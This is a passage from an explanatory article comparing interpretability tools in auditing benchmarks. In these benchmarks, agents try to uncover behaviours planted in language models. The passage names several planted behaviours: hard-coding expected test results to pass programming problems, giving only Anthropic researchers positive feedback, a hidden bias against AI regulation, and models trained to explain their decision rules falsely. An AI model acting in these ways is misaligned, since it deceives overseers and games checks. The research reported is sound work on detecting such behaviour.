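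With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading any activations. It had another model write many opening texts, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

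These averages hide large differences between behaviours. In a model trained on documents, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools that work on activations helped the agent find it, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The SAE, the lens and the oracle probably didn't help because they took their activations from 50 generic prompts, which gave the model little reason to think it was talking to an Anthropic researcher.

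A failure in this game doesn't prove that the instrument missed the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. An audit should therefore score the tool's output separately from the user's conclusion. Also, 16 attempts on one model measure how reliably the agent identifies that model's behaviour, not how well the tool would work on 16 new models.

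Zhong and colleagues set a narrower task. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed fields, such as the features of a car. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely and some to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a copy's answers, with or without a tool's output for the same ten inputs, and had to predict that copy's other answers. The table shows the agent's accuracy in percent, with margins of error of about 2 points.

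| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The only tools that consistently helped were the gradient, which is the derivative of the yes-minus-no score with respect to each field, and relevance patching, which is a refinement of the gradient. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any tool.

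The researchers also used 80 of the models to check what each tool's scores depended on. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47 percent of the variation in scores between fields, and whether the hidden rule used the field explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 percent. The logit lens was evidently picking up what the prompt was about rather than what decided the answer. The two tools have different readout targets, and a tool scores better on the benchmark when its target matches what the benchmark tests. A test of which unstated concept the model was representing might well reverse the tools' ranking.

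In both benchmarks, researchers planted the properties by narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with the training method, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Results also depend on the scoring method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores an activation oracle by how relevant a judge model rates its description, and the logit lens by how much probability it gives to relevant words. For each tool, it reports the best of two or three layers. These choices suit its comparison of training methods, but the two scores aren't on a common scale, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know the best layer in advance.

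### What to put in a coverage statement

A coverage statement should let a reader judge how much it means when the tools find nothing. For each instrument, the auditor should list the four choices, the model version and the range of inputs. The auditor should report recall separately for each kind of signal, with the number of cases, a confidence bound, the false alarm rate and the best baseline's score. The statement should also include how the auditor planted the signals, which directions none of the linear readers picks up and at what cut-off, and how much of the behaviour in question changes when someone swaps the unread part. The table should also list untested kinds of content, marked "unknown".

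For the constructed audit, the central part could read: "On English prompts, the two tools together found 99 percent of one-token concepts at the last token, 94 percent at earlier tokens and 73 percent in early layers. They also found 85 percent of concepts without a token. They found none of 100 signals about who does what to whom, so their failure to find such a signal is not evidence that it is absent. We planted every signal by adding directions to activations. We have not tested other languages or anything the model learned in ordinary training."
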